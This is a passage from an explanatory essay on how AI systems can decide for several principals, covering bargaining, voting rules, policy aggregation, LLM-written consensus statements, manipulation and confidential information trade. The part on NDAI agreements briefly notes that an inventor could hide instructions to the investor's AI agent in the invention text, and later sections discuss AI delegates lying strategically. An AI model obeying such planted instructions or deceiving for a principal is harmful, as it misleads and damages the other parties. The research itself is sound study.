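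The formula has a flaw that the product rule alone does not have. It subtracts a cost from a number with no natural unit, so someone has to fix a common scale. Suppose a precedent gives Ruth a gain of 3 and Tom a gain of 4, a product of 12, while simulated bargaining gives each of them 4 at an extra cost of 5, a net score of 11. The system follows the precedent. If Tom's utilities are multiplied by ten, which doesn't change his preferences, the scores become 120 and 155, and the system simulates a negotiation instead.

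The researchers also ran a small experiment with four models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3. They used 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule, for example by opening a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it cannot reach. In half of the stories, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. In the other half, only the rule-breaker would gain, and not much. Models told to apply rules produced little text and did well when only the rule-breaker would gain, but poorly when everyone would benefit. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but produced the most text. When the models chose between the two methods themselves, both their accuracy and the amount of text they produced fell in between.

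This shows that prompts can make a model vary its effort, but the accuracy figures mean less than they seem to. The researchers defined the correct answers by mutual benefit, and the simulated-bargaining instructions told the models to treat mutual benefit as the moral answer. The experiment included no actual bargaining, and the stories stated the benefits and harms, which a real agent would have to estimate.

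Simulated bargaining also lacks the protection that a BATNA gives in a real negotiation. Bob can refuse an offer below 24, even if the other side has misjudged what the bakery's offer is worth to him. If the model of the absent collaborator's preferences is wrong, she has no chance to refuse and finds out after the agent has opened the file.

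## Voting rules run by software

Suppose the robot now belongs to all sixty households in Ruth and Tom's building. Bargaining would work badly here because any one household could block an agreement. It is also unclear what would happen if a household refused. A resident who dislikes how the robot cleans the shared stairs cannot take her share of the stairs elsewhere, so she has no usable BATNA. Few residents could put numbers on their preferences, but voting only requires them to rank a handful of proposals, which most could do. However, voting removes their veto, so a majority can leave some of them worse off than they were before the robot came.

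### From a list of options to an action

A vote has four steps. Somebody draws up the options, and the system then collects a ranking from each principal, computes the winner, and acts on the result.

Elections on paper need a short list of options, and a short list can exclude the best one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2016 Brexit referendum as an example. Voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, so no arrangement in between could win, however many people would have supported it. Software can handle far more options, as the food-donation system did by predicting votes on hundreds of recipients.

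Software can also collect ballots repeatedly, as the avatars in Grandi's story do when a decision has long-term consequences. When delegates vote, their competence matters, because a language model may attempt a strategic vote and miscalculate its effect under the rule. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets out to measure this failure, among others. The counting can be as complicated as the designers like, within limits that the next example shows. Because the system may act on the result at once, a miscount can do damage before anyone asks for a recount.

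### Winners that are hard to find

Suppose nine residents rank three proposals. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B (6 to 3), B to C (7 to 2) and C to A (5 to 4), so the pairwise majorities form a cycle, as in Arrow's setting. Two well-known rules resolve such cycles sensibly.

*Kemeny's rule* selects the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots. A ranking gets one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair of options the opposite way. The ranking A, B, C has 3 disagreements over A and B, 2 over B and C, and 5 over A and C, for a total of 10. Each of the other five rankings has at least 12, so A, B, C wins.

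*Dodgson's rule* picks the option that needs the fewest changes to the ballots to beat every other option. Each change swaps two neighbouring options on one ballot. A needs one swap, because if a single voter moved it above C, it would have a majority over C too. B needs two swaps and C needs three, so A wins again.

An and Du list both rules among those that are attractive but hard to compute exactly at scale. Finding the winner under either is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the partition problem discussed earlier for indivisible goods. For Kemeny's rule, the difficulty comes much more from the number of options than from the number of voters. Three options have only 6 possible rankings, but ten have 3,628,800 and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. With five options and a million voters, a program needs ten pairwise totals and then has only 120 rankings to check. Designers can therefore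 use the rule on a shortlist, but someone has to choose which options go on it.

Collecting the ballots can take more work than counting them. A resident who compares two proposals at a time needs 60 comparisons to find her favourite among 61 and at least 279 to rank them all, and few people would answer that many questions about a robot.

Some rules need fewer comparisons. In one, the residents take turns striking out the proposal they like least among those that remain. With 60 residents and 61 proposals, one proposal is left after everyone has had a turn. This takes at most 1,830 comparisons, about 30 per resident. It also restores some of the protection that the residents lost when they gave up bargaining, because the surviving proposal belongs to what the economist Hervé Moulin called the *proportional veto core*. Roughly, a group with 30% of the voters can block an option if its members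 all prefer the same 70% of the options to it, and the core contains the options that no group can block.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, prove that the number of comparisons needed to find such an option grows in proportion to the number of voters times the number of options, and that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Protecting minorities can thus take less communication than collecting complete rankings, but the number of comparisons still rises with each added option.

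### What rankings leave out

Rankings also omit how strongly people prefer one option to another. In an invented example, two principals value option A at 0.51 and option B at 0.49, while a third values A at 0 and B at 1. A wins by two votes to one, although its total value is 1.02 and B's is 1.98.

*Distortion* measures this loss. For a single vote, it is the best option's total utility divided by the winner's, here 1.98/1.02, or about 1.94. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest ratio possible with any utilities that fit the ballots. For majority rule between two options, it can come close to 3. If 51 of 100 people barely prefer A and value both options at about 0.5, while the other 49 value B at 1 and A at 0, A wins with a total utility of about 25.5, compared with about 74.5 for B.

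A crude rule can do far worse when there are more options. Suppose 100 people each name a favourite among ten options, and A wins with 11 votes. A's supporters may hardly care which option wins, valuing each at about 0.1, while the other 89 people value A at 0. Option B gets only 10 votes, but its supporters may value it at 1, and the remaining 79 people may value it at just under 0.5, nearly as much as their own favourites. A's total value is then about 1.1 and B's is about 50.6, or 46 times as much.

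In these examples, each person's numbers add up to 1, which is one of the two debatable standards for normalisation. Distortion is useful only to a designer who accepts a common scale. Such a designer could ask people for numbers instead of rankings, but would then have to worry about people exaggerating.

### Bargaining in random pairs

Negotiation can bring out how much people care, because people who bargain give way on what matters less to them. Fain and colleagues use this in *sequential deliberation*, a series of bargains between random pairs of people. They give a limit of about 1.208 on its distortion, the ratio of the expected total dissatisfaction to the lowest possible total. The limit holds when the options form a *median graph*, a network in which, for any three points, exactly one point lies between each pair. The options form such a graph when, for example, each is a list of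 yes-or-no decisions on projects.

A single project shows where the number comes from. Let *p* be the share of people who want it, and suppose that this is a majority. The project goes ahead if both members of the pair want it, or if one of them does and the previous decision included it. In the long run, its probability *x* of going ahead therefore satisfies

$$x=p^2+2p(1-p)x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

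The ratio is largest, at about 1.21, when about 71% of people want the project. The project then goes ahead about 86% of the time, and on average 35% of people are dissatisfied, compared with 29% if it always went ahead. Dissatisfaction adds up across projects, so adding more projects cannot raise the ratio above this maximum.

Repeating the bargains improves the guarantee, because a single bargain that starts from somebody's favourite list can reach a ratio of 1.316. No method in which pairs choose efficient compromises between their favourites can guarantee less than 1.125, so there is little room for improvement. The result is also Pareto optimal for the whole population, although only two people negotiate at a time. The expected square of total dissatisfaction stays within a constant factor of the best possible, so very bad outcomes must be rare. There is no such limit when the decision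 follows a randomly chosen person's wishes.

A majority vote on each project would do even better under these assumptions, with a ratio of exactly 1, but the organiser must already know what the projects are. The advantage of sequential deliberation is that a pair can propose something nobody had listed, such as new gym equipment and scholarship money instead of a whole new gym.

### Decisions that belong together

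The guarantee assumes that every project matters equally to everybody. Without that assumption, separate majority votes can reject projects that together would benefit everybody. Suppose that three projects each give +3 to a different principal and −1 to the other two. Each project loses its vote by two to one, and everybody ends up with 0. Adopting all three would have given each principal 3 − 1 − 1 = +1.

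The principals could instead vote on packages. Three projects can form eight packages, including the empty one, but majority voting over these produces a cycle. All three principals prefer the full package to nothing. Two of them prefer a package with only their own two projects, which gives each of them +2 and the third principal −2. A different majority prefers to drop one of those projects, and another prefers nothing to the single project that remains. Borda count does better here because it selects the full package. If tied packages share their points, the full package gets 12, each package of two projects gets 11, each single project gets 10, and doing nothing gets 9.

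But the number of packages doubles with each added project, so twenty projects form more than a million packages. The problem is worse for a machine that acts over time. Its earlier decisions affect which later ones are possible, so the natural package is a whole policy.

### Voting over whole policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, work out how principals can vote on policies without listing them. In their test problem, an inspector can visit at most one of five warehouses at a time, and each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident. That makes 3⁵ = 243 situations with six possible actions in each, and about 10¹⁸⁹ policies even without counting those that randomize. Unlike Alice and Bob in Critch's theorem, the principals agree about how the warehouses behave, but they care about different warehouses.

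The method describes a policy by how often it leads to each action in each situation. The possible lists of frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and a principal's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies. A policy's place in her ranking can then be measured by the share of the polytope's volume that represents policies she likes less. Multiplying all her rewards by ten does not change this share.

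Suppose the robot either drills, fries or vacuums every evening. Ruth hates only the drilling, Tom only the smell of frying, and Ruth's mother only the vacuuming. A policy assigns each job a share of the evenings, so the policies form a triangle. Ruth prefers an equal split to every policy with more drilling. Those policies fill a smaller triangle with sides two-thirds as long, and so 4/9 of the area. By symmetry, each of the three prefers the equal split to about 44% of all policies. No policy can raise this percentage for all three, because at least one job must take up at least a third of the evenings.

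Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many principals there are, there is always a policy that each of them likes at least as much as a share 1/*e* (about 37%) of all policies. The policy used in the proof lies at the body's centre of gravity. The policies that a principal values as much as this one form a flat cut through the body, and a theorem by Branko Grünbaum shows that any flat cut through the centre of gravity leaves at least 1/*e* of the volume on each side. Cases like the three noisy jobs, with more and more jobs and people, show that no higher share can be guaranteed in general.

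The central policy doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, so the guarantee is weak. The paper's algorithm looks for the highest share that a policy can offer everyone, which could be 99% in a particular case. It tries one percentage after another, using linear programming to check whether some policy reaches it. The proportional veto core also carries over. Each principal in turn removes roughly her share of the volume, starting with what she likes least, and some policies always remain.

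Familiar voting rules become harder to compute in this setting. Under plurality, the winner is the policy that is ideal for the largest number of principals. Finding that policy, or even a reasonably close approximation, is NP-hard. Approval voting is easy to compute if everyone approves of a large share of policies, but NP-hard if people approve of less than their top eighth. The difficulty of computing Borda count is an open question. Alamdari and colleagues used general-purpose optimisation software for all of these rules, and it was able to solve the warehouse problems.

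The comparison used the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well relative to their own best and worst policies. With five principals who each cared about one warehouse, maximising the sum of rewards gave an index of 0.44 and almost ignored one principal. Borda count and the algorithm that offers everyone the highest share both gave 0.02. With ten principals and overlapping interests, the index was 0.20 for maximising the sum, 0.10 for Borda count and 0.06 for the highest-share algorithm.

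Part of this advantage arises because Alamdari and colleagues drew the size of each principal's penalties at random, which made the sum favour whoever got large ones. If large penalties reflected real harm, ignoring them would be a form of distortion.

Volume also depends on how the designers describe the actions. If they split vacuuming into "vacuum the hall" and "vacuum the stairs", more of the possible policies involve a lot of vacuuming, so one-third vacuuming looks good by comparison. Ruth's mother then prefers the equal split between the three kinds of noise to 74% of policies, while Ruth and Tom each prefer it to only 30%. An algorithm that equalises these shares would have the robot do more vacuuming, although nobody's preferences have changed.

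### When a language model writes the options

In the methods so far, the options are projects or policies that can be described in advance. *Generative social choice* instead has a language model write the options, which are statements. Fish and colleagues ask the model to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and to write the statement that would best satisfy a group.

The procedure uses these requests to sum up a range of opinions in a few statements. To choose five statements for 100 people, it looks for a statement and 20 people such that the least satisfied of the 20 is as satisfied as possible. It assigns the statement to those 20 people, sets them aside and repeats the search among the rest. If the model answers every request perfectly, the result has a property called *balanced justified representation*. In this example, the property means that no group of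 20 or more people could find a statement that they would all rate at or above some level while all rating their assigned statements below it. The guarantee covers all possible statements, including those that nobody wrote.

The request for a new statement has to include information about everyone concerned, which may not fit into a prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that if each request can cover at most an eighth of the participants, no procedure can guarantee representation without an exponential number of requests. By their formula, five statements for 10,000 people could take about 10⁷² requests. However, the proof relies on contrived opinions, where almost any set of people has a statement that only they like. If opinions have more structure, random samples of participants are very likely to be enough, and their size does not depend on the size of the population.

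In a pilot on abortion policy, 100 US residents explained their views, and GPT-4o helped turn these into five statements. The model's predictions of how people would rate a statement were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Fish and colleagues then matched each statement to 20 people in a new sample of 100. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". This is good evidence that the statements covered the range of opinion. But people with opposite views can all feel well represented by such a list, and somebody still has to decide the policy.

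*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended the guarantee to imperfect models and to a limit on the total number of words. Suppose predicted ratings are off by at most one level and the model finds statements with at least 80% of the maximum possible support. A group then has grounds for complaint only if it is 25% larger than its fair share requires and every member's statement falls more than two levels short of what they could all have had.

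The PROSE system also uses GPT-4o but needs only unstructured text from each person. On comments from 41 participants in a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, its statements scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for the best of four simpler methods. These scores are GPT-4o's predictions, not the participants' own ratings. They came from a different prompt from the one PROSE uses, and the predictions from the two prompts agreed only loosely, so those from at least one prompt must often be wrong about what people think.

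Choosing one statement for a group is harder than choosing a list. The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, drafts statements of common ground. It samples 16 drafts from a language model and keeps the one that wins a vote predicted for the group. It does this four times, and the group then ranks the four winners. Both the predicted and the actual votes use the Schulze rule, which selects an option that beats every other by majority whenever there is one. Chooi and colleagues object that such a rule can let a slight majority override a minority. In their example, a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority likes the insult best, it wins, because the Schulze rule gives the 99 summaries no more weight than a single one.

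One proposal is to choose a statement from the proportional veto core, measuring the share of options that a group prefers by how often a language model would write them. A small minority can then block a statement that insults it, since it prefers almost everything else the model would write. The number of drafts and questions to voters depends on how precise the guarantee should be, not on the size of the population. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many. So far the evidence comes only from invented people whose preferences ChatGPT supplied. In those tests, the Schulze and plurality rules sometimes chose statements far outside the core. Language models that wrote a common statement directly did well, but much less so when poorly tuned to the population.

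All these methods give power to whoever controls the model. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that a model that writes the options gains a new form of control over the agenda, and that a vote on finished statements cannot remove biases in how the model wrote them. Their method builds in fairness as the model writes. A separate language model represents each person, and a statement's value to her is the probability that her model would write it. The program considers the possible next words at each point and chooses a lottery over complete statements that maximises the product of everyone's expected values. Nash's rule also maximises this product when every BATNA is zero. The resulting lottery is fair in the sense that a group with 30% of the people, for example, could not do better for its members by choosing the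 statement itself 30% of the time and getting nothing otherwise.

The exact method is practical only for very short texts. Blair and Larson checked it on four-word statements with three choices for each word, which gives 81 possible statements. Fifty words would give about 7 × 10²³. For longer texts, they search for a single statement that makes the least satisfied person's score as high as possible. In their tests, this gave the worst-off person a higher score than the Habermas machine did. But the score is a probability of writing the statement, which only partly reflects agreement with it. Every added word lowers the score, so a short statement can score higher than a fuller one that people would like better.

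### Voting rules learned from data

Designers can train a neural network to act as a voting rule instead of choosing an existing rule. The network may imitate a rule such as Kemeny's that takes too long to compute, or it may learn to produce high total utility for a particular population. An and Du report that a network can imitate a rule very accurately without being faithful to it. Hornischer and Terzopoulou found networks that usually picked the same winner as the rule they copied, but often violated its defining principles when the ballots differed from those in training. Many of these principles matter only for rare combinations of ballots, which a network may never see in training.

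Other systems learn a voting rule without anyone intending it. The reward models behind language models are an example. The usual formula for comparing two answers *y* and *z* is

$$P(y\text{ beats }z)=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

where *r* is the learned reward and σ is a function that turns any difference into a probability. When people disagree, the best fit gives the highest reward to the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, provided that every pair comes up equally often. This is Borda count. An and Du credit the general result to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

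For example, suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it wins 70% overall, while C wins 20%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most people rank A first. Without C, A would score higher than B. Choosing B isn't necessarily a mistake, because the rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If the 60% like B almost as much as A, while the 40% strongly dislike A, B has the higher total utility.

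Designers can change the training objective so that the network follows pairwise majorities, and An and Du describe smooth versions of Kemeny's rule and other rules for this purpose. These fix the problem with A and B, but every objective in An and Du's comparison violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem applies to any procedure that turns rankings into a ranking, whether a person or a training run devised it. When three voters' rankings form a circle, a network that treats all voters alike and all options alike has to give the three options equal scores. Designers can add terms to the objective that penalise violations, but the weights on those terms then determine which principle the network violates. The theorem applies less neatly to language models, because their possible answers are almost unlimited and change during training.

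Training can still make violations rarer. An and Du describe work by Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, who measured how often voting rules break desirable principles on realistic ballots. Well-known rules broke them frequently, and networks trained for the population in question broke them less often. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more possible winners, every deterministic rule without a dictator sometimes lets a voter gain by casting a false ballot. Researchers have also trained networks against simulated manipulators to make such strategic voting succeed less often, but a real voter may find a manipulation that the simulation did not include.

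## Getting honest reports and trading information

Just as a voter can cast a false ballot, a principal in bargaining can overstate her BATNA. Suppose Alice and Bob again divide a cake under Nash's product rule. Alice's leftovers are still worth 10 to her, but the bakery's offer is now worth only 20 to Bob. If both report honestly, the rule picks the bet on the colour, which each of them values at 27. If Bob claims that the offer is worth 24, the rule picks an agreement worth about 25.25 to Alice and 27.39 to Bob. His lie gains him 0.39 and leaves Alice 1.75 worse off.

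### How far Bob can bluff

Other claims give these results in the same invented example:

| Bob claims | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (true) | 27 | 27 |
| 23 | 27 | 27 |
| 24 | 25.25 | 27.39 |
| 27 | 18.5 | 28.89 |
| 29 | 14 | 29.22 |
| 30 | 10 (no deal) | 20 (no deal) |

Exaggerating changes nothing until Bob claims more than about 23.2, because the bet is a corner of the frontier and remains the rule's choice up to that point. Above that, the more he claims, the more he gains, up to 29.44, the most he could get from any deal Alice would accept. If he claims more than 29.44, the deal fails and he loses 7. He can stop just short of that limit if he knows Alice's BATNA, but otherwise he risks losing the deal.

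Alice can bluff too. If she claims 26 and Bob claims 28, no agreement satisfies both, because Bob can get at most 27.2 when Alice gets 26. They fall back on 10 and 20, although a deal worth 27 to each was available.

Critch pointed to the economic literature on incentive compatibility as a good start on this problem. Two theorems from that literature show how much a designer can hope to achieve.

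### Two limits on honest procedures

The first is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. A voting rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a better result by casting a false ballot. The theorem shows that no rule is strategy-proof if it accepts every possible ranking, picks a single winner without using chance, has three or more possible winners, and has no dictator.

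For example, five residents use Borda count to choose among three proposals, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. Three residents rank the proposals A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B wins by 7 points to 6. If one of the three residents who prefer A moves B to last place, A and B tie at 6. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, that resident's first choice, A, wins.

Relaxing these conditions makes strategy-proof rules possible. With two options, majority rule is strategy-proof. Drawing one ballot at random and following it is also strategy-proof, although it can produce a result that nearly everybody dislikes. A third approach works when preferences have a known structure. Suppose the residents vote on when the robot must stop for the night, and each prefers hours closer to her favourite. If the system picks the median of the reported hours, someone who wants an earlier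 time than the median can only leave it unchanged or push it later by lying, so she has no reason to lie.

The second theorem, which Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite published in 1983, concerns a seller who owns one indivisible thing and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only their own value for it. The values are independent, each could lie anywhere in some continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade would benefit both. Then no procedure has all of these properties:

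- *Efficiency*: they trade exactly when the buyer values the thing more than the seller does.
- *Incentive compatibility*: each does best on average by reporting honestly if the other does.
- *Voluntary participation*: nobody expects to lose by taking part, whatever their value.
- *No subsidy*: outsiders do not add money.

To see why, suppose Tom wants to buy Ruth's Saturday with the robot, which is worth $40 to her and $70 to him. If the price Tom pays depends on his own report, he will understate his value. For him to buy exactly when he values the day more than Ruth does, the price has to be her value, $40. By the same reasoning, Ruth has to receive Tom's value, $70, so somebody else must supply the missing $30. Other schemes can spread the payments differently, but any scheme that is efficient and rewards honesty gives each person the same expected gain, apart from a fixed fee. A fee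 would drive away people who hardly expect to trade.

The loss need not be large. If all values from $0 to $100 are equally likely, a fixed price of $50 is strategy-proof and captures 75% of the possible gains. The best procedure without a subsidy lets them trade only if Tom values the day at least $25 more than Ruth does, and it captures 84%. The theorem also assumes that one side owns everything at the start. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with roughly equal shares can sometimes trade efficiently, which is encouraging for a jointly owned system.

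### A machine that lies for you

Suppose Ruth and Tom instead write down sealed prices and trade at the midpoint if Tom's offer is at least as high as Ruth's asking price. Ruth will ask for more than her value, and Tom will offer less than his. With the same equally likely values, there is an equilibrium in which Ruth asks for $25 plus two-thirds of her value and Tom offers $8.33 plus two-thirds of his. She therefore asks for $51.67, he offers $55, and they trade at $53.33.

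A designer can build this shading into a machine. Ruth enters 40, Tom enters 70, and the machine works out the two false prices and trades at $53.33. Neither gains by misreporting if the other is honest, because the machine already chooses the best false price for each of them. This is an example of the *revelation principle*. Whatever people can achieve in an equilibrium of some procedure, they can also achieve in an equilibrium of another procedure where they report honestly. Designers therefore need to search only among procedures where people report honestly, and a proof that none of these can do something covers all other procedures too.

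But the outcome is no better than before. If the day is worth only $60 to Tom, his offer would be $48.33, so the honest machine cancels a trade that could have gained the two of them $20 in total. The machine also has to be given Ruth's and Tom's beliefs about each other, because the best lie depends on them. If Tom has found out that Ruth's value is low, he can gain by entering a number below his true value. And both have to trust the machine with their true values, which the other side would like to see.

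### Software that looks for the best lie

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed that voting rules could be safe from manipulation if a profitable lie is too hard to find. Others later proved that many rules are NP-hard to manipulate. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) notes that these proofs assume an unlimited number of candidates, votes with different weights, or uncertainty about how others will vote. The proofs also concern only the worst case. Single transferable vote is one of the few rules that are hard for even a single voter to manipulate, but Toby Walsh found it easy to manipulate in experiments cited in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017).

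Computational hardness never gave much protection against manipulation in elections with few options. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) points out that manipulation by a single voter cannot be computationally hard when the number of options is fixed, because the number of possible ballots is then fixed too. With five options there are only 120 rankings, and a program that knows the other ballots can try them all.

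In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) proved a more general result for rules that choose among four or more options and treat them all alike. If voters' rankings are random, the chance that somebody can manipulate is at least $10^{-4}\epsilon^2n^{-3}q^{-30}$, where *n* is the number of voters, *q* the number of options and ε the rule's distance from a dictatorship. Opportunities to manipulate therefore cannot become exponentially rare as the electorate grows. The bound is useless as a practical estimate, since it is below 10⁻²⁸ for 100 voters and four options.

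An experiment in which software had to learn to manipulate votes is a better guide to practice. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks saw only partial information, such as which candidate would win each pairwise contest. They easily learned to exploit Borda count. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks learned to exploit it too under two of three models of how voters' preferences arise.

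Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, resisted the networks well, but a manipulator with full information could gain quite a lot by exploiting it. The most resistant rules overall were Minimax, which picks the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which ignores the weakest defeat in every cycle. These two also offered fewer opportunities to a fully informed manipulator, who gained less than under instant runoff. Instant runoff seems to rely partly on useful lies being hard to find, and AI delegates with better software, or better predictions of other people's votes, could erode that protection. These results concern one manipulator among honest voters, and a group of strategic delegates might behave quite differently.

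Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had language models submit preferences in markets such as school admissions. The models reported honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But their honesty did not closely follow the incentives, since one procedure that always rewards honesty did not always produce more honest reports than one that sometimes penalises it.

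*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models as advisers who know a number and want the listener to act on a higher one. In the standard theory, such an adviser gives only a vague range. By default, the models stated the true number plus their own bias, so a listener could recover the true number by subtracting the bias. When told how many ranges to use, the strongest reasoning model worked out the exact strategic ranges in 84% to 99% of its messages. Using those ranges would have made the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 conditions, so the models lost nothing by being honest here. It would be unwise to rely on the same honesty from a delegate whose principal has told it to win.

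### Changing the voters, or adding to them

A strategy-proof rule guarantees at most that people report the values they have. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) considers people who sway a system by changing those values or changing whose values count. Designers can count only their allies' values, ask loaded questions or draw the voting districts in their own favor. After the system has started, others can forcibly assimilate their rivals or, in the extreme case, kill them. A system that follows the values of everyone currently alive may give people a motive to kill those who disagree with them.

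Less violent versions are more likely in Ruth and Tom's kitchen. If Tom spends a week telling Ruth's mother that frying is dangerous, she may honestly vote against cooking. If he believes what he tells her, it is hard to say what he did wrong. Baum accepts that some ways of changing people's values are good, such as teaching ethics, so designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad. They cannot base it on the group's values, because the influence changes those values. They could record everybody's values on a fixed date, which would make later persuasion pointless, but the system would then also ignore honest changes of mind.

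Software also makes it much easier to vote more than once. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by casting extra ballots under invented identities. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that no rule that accepts all preferences can be false-name-proof and also meet two modest conditions: that nobody does better by not voting, and that the rule treats all options alike. Dropping the last condition helps. Suppose the robot keeps its present schedule unless every ballot asks for the new one. A single ballot for the old schedule then prevails even against a thousand fake ballots for the new one. But this rule heavily favours leaving things as they are.

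Copies distort bargaining as well. If two companies divide $90 million under the product rule and get nothing without a deal, each receives $45 million. If one of them enters as two principals, the rule divides the money three ways and that company collects $60 million. The obvious remedy is to check identities before bargaining starts. This is fairly easy for people with passports but harder for a company with forty subsidiaries, because somebody has to decide what counts as one principal.

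### The price of what Bob knows

So far, the principals' private information has been about what they want. In Critch's third problem, information trade, only one of them has seen certain facts about the world.

Suppose Bob thinks the cake will be green because he has seen the baker's shopping list. If Alice saw the list, she too would put the chance of green at 90%, and would realise that the bet on the colour is worth 3 to her, not 27. Both would then prefer a lottery that gives Bob the whole cake with a probability of 75% and otherwise splits it. Given their shared belief, Alice would expect 5 from the lottery and Bob would expect 27.5.

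It is hard for Alice and Bob to reach that outcome. Before Alice sees the list, she has no reason to exchange a bet she values at 27 for a lottery worth 5. Once she has seen it, she will refuse the bet and ask for half the cake. If Bob gives in, he gets 20 and has lost 7 by showing her the list, so he does best to keep it to himself.

Critch suggested that each principal could state their beliefs as a function of the other's, and a machine could then look for a pair of beliefs that satisfies both functions. He saw that several pairs might do so. For example, if Alice and Bob each promise to believe whatever the other believes, any probability they share does. The method also doesn't explain why Bob would hand over valuable information without payment.

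### Agents that can forget

Economists know this problem from the sale of inventions. An investor wants to see an idea before paying for it, but after seeing it she no longer has to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes having AI agents examine the idea instead. The agents run inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read.

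In their model, an invention is worth ω if the investor backs it and a fraction $\alpha_0$ of that if the inventor develops it alone. The investor can use anything she learns without paying, so without protection the inventor reveals nothing and keeps $\alpha_0\omega$. With the secure hardware, they proceed as follows:

1. Both sides choose whether to send an agent. If either refuses, they are back in the unprotected case.
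2. The investor gives her agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives his agent the invention.
3. Inside the hardware, the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either declines, it deletes everything.

The agents use Nash's rule, so they divide the extra value equally and the inventor receives

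$$P=\frac{1+\alpha_0}{2}\,\omega$$

For an invention worth $1 million with backing and $400,000 without it, the price is $700,000. The inventor and the investor each gain $300,000 compared with no deal, so the inventor has good reason to reveal everything.

This result requires agents that serve their principals faithfully and hardware that nobody finds it worthwhile to break. Stephenson and colleagues relax both assumptions. When the investor's agent makes random errors in its offers, the budget limits how much it can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. If the best possible invention is worth 1 and the inventor's share is 60%, the investor still profits on average until the errors reach 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a budget limit. These errors average out to zero, but an inventor could also hide instructions to the investor's agent in the description of his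 invention, which would cause errors that all go in one direction.

For the hardware, they suggest splitting the secret among five providers so that at least three must collude to steal it. They assume a 0.5% chance of detecting a breach at one provider and that larger conspiracies are easier to detect, which gives a 4.4% chance of catching three together. If each would lose $7.5 billion in future business, stealing a secret worth less than about $1 billion would be unprofitable. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. If the three breaches are no easier to detect together than separately, that figure drops to about $340 million. The calculation covers only companies that fear losing revenue, not a government that orders its own providers to open the hardware.

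The agents must also recognise when it is safe to reveal information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten language models the inventor's side of such a negotiation and had another model score each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed. The hardware was simulated.

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They are not secure | 0.30 |
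| They are secure (statement only) | 0.45 |
| They are secure, and a technical check passed | 0.47 |
| They are secure, but the check failed | 0.09 |

The bare statement raised disclosure by almost half, although anyone could have written it. The passed check is the real evidence, but it added little on average because the models reacted differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed 71% less than with the statement alone. A failed check made all ten models more cautious. It may be safer for the principals to have ordinary software check the hardware before they hand over the secret, and then to tell the agent how much it may reveal.

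Alice and Bob could use the same arrangement. Their agents would inspect the shopping list and agree on the lottery, or forget the list if they couldn't agree. But Bob's offer to negotiate itself reveals information, because he would be unlikely to offer to sell evidence that proved him wrong. Stephenson and colleagues mention a larger example, the Manhattan Project, where just knowing that a controlled chain reaction had been achieved would have helped rival programmes.

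### Computing with secret inputs

Cryptography can replace some of the trust in hardware. In *secure multi-party computation*, several people calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Ruth's mother want to know what an upgrade to the robot is worth to them in total. Their private values are $30, $50 and $20. Each person splits their number into three random parts that add up to it once any thousands are dropped from the sum, then keeps one part and gives one to each of the others.

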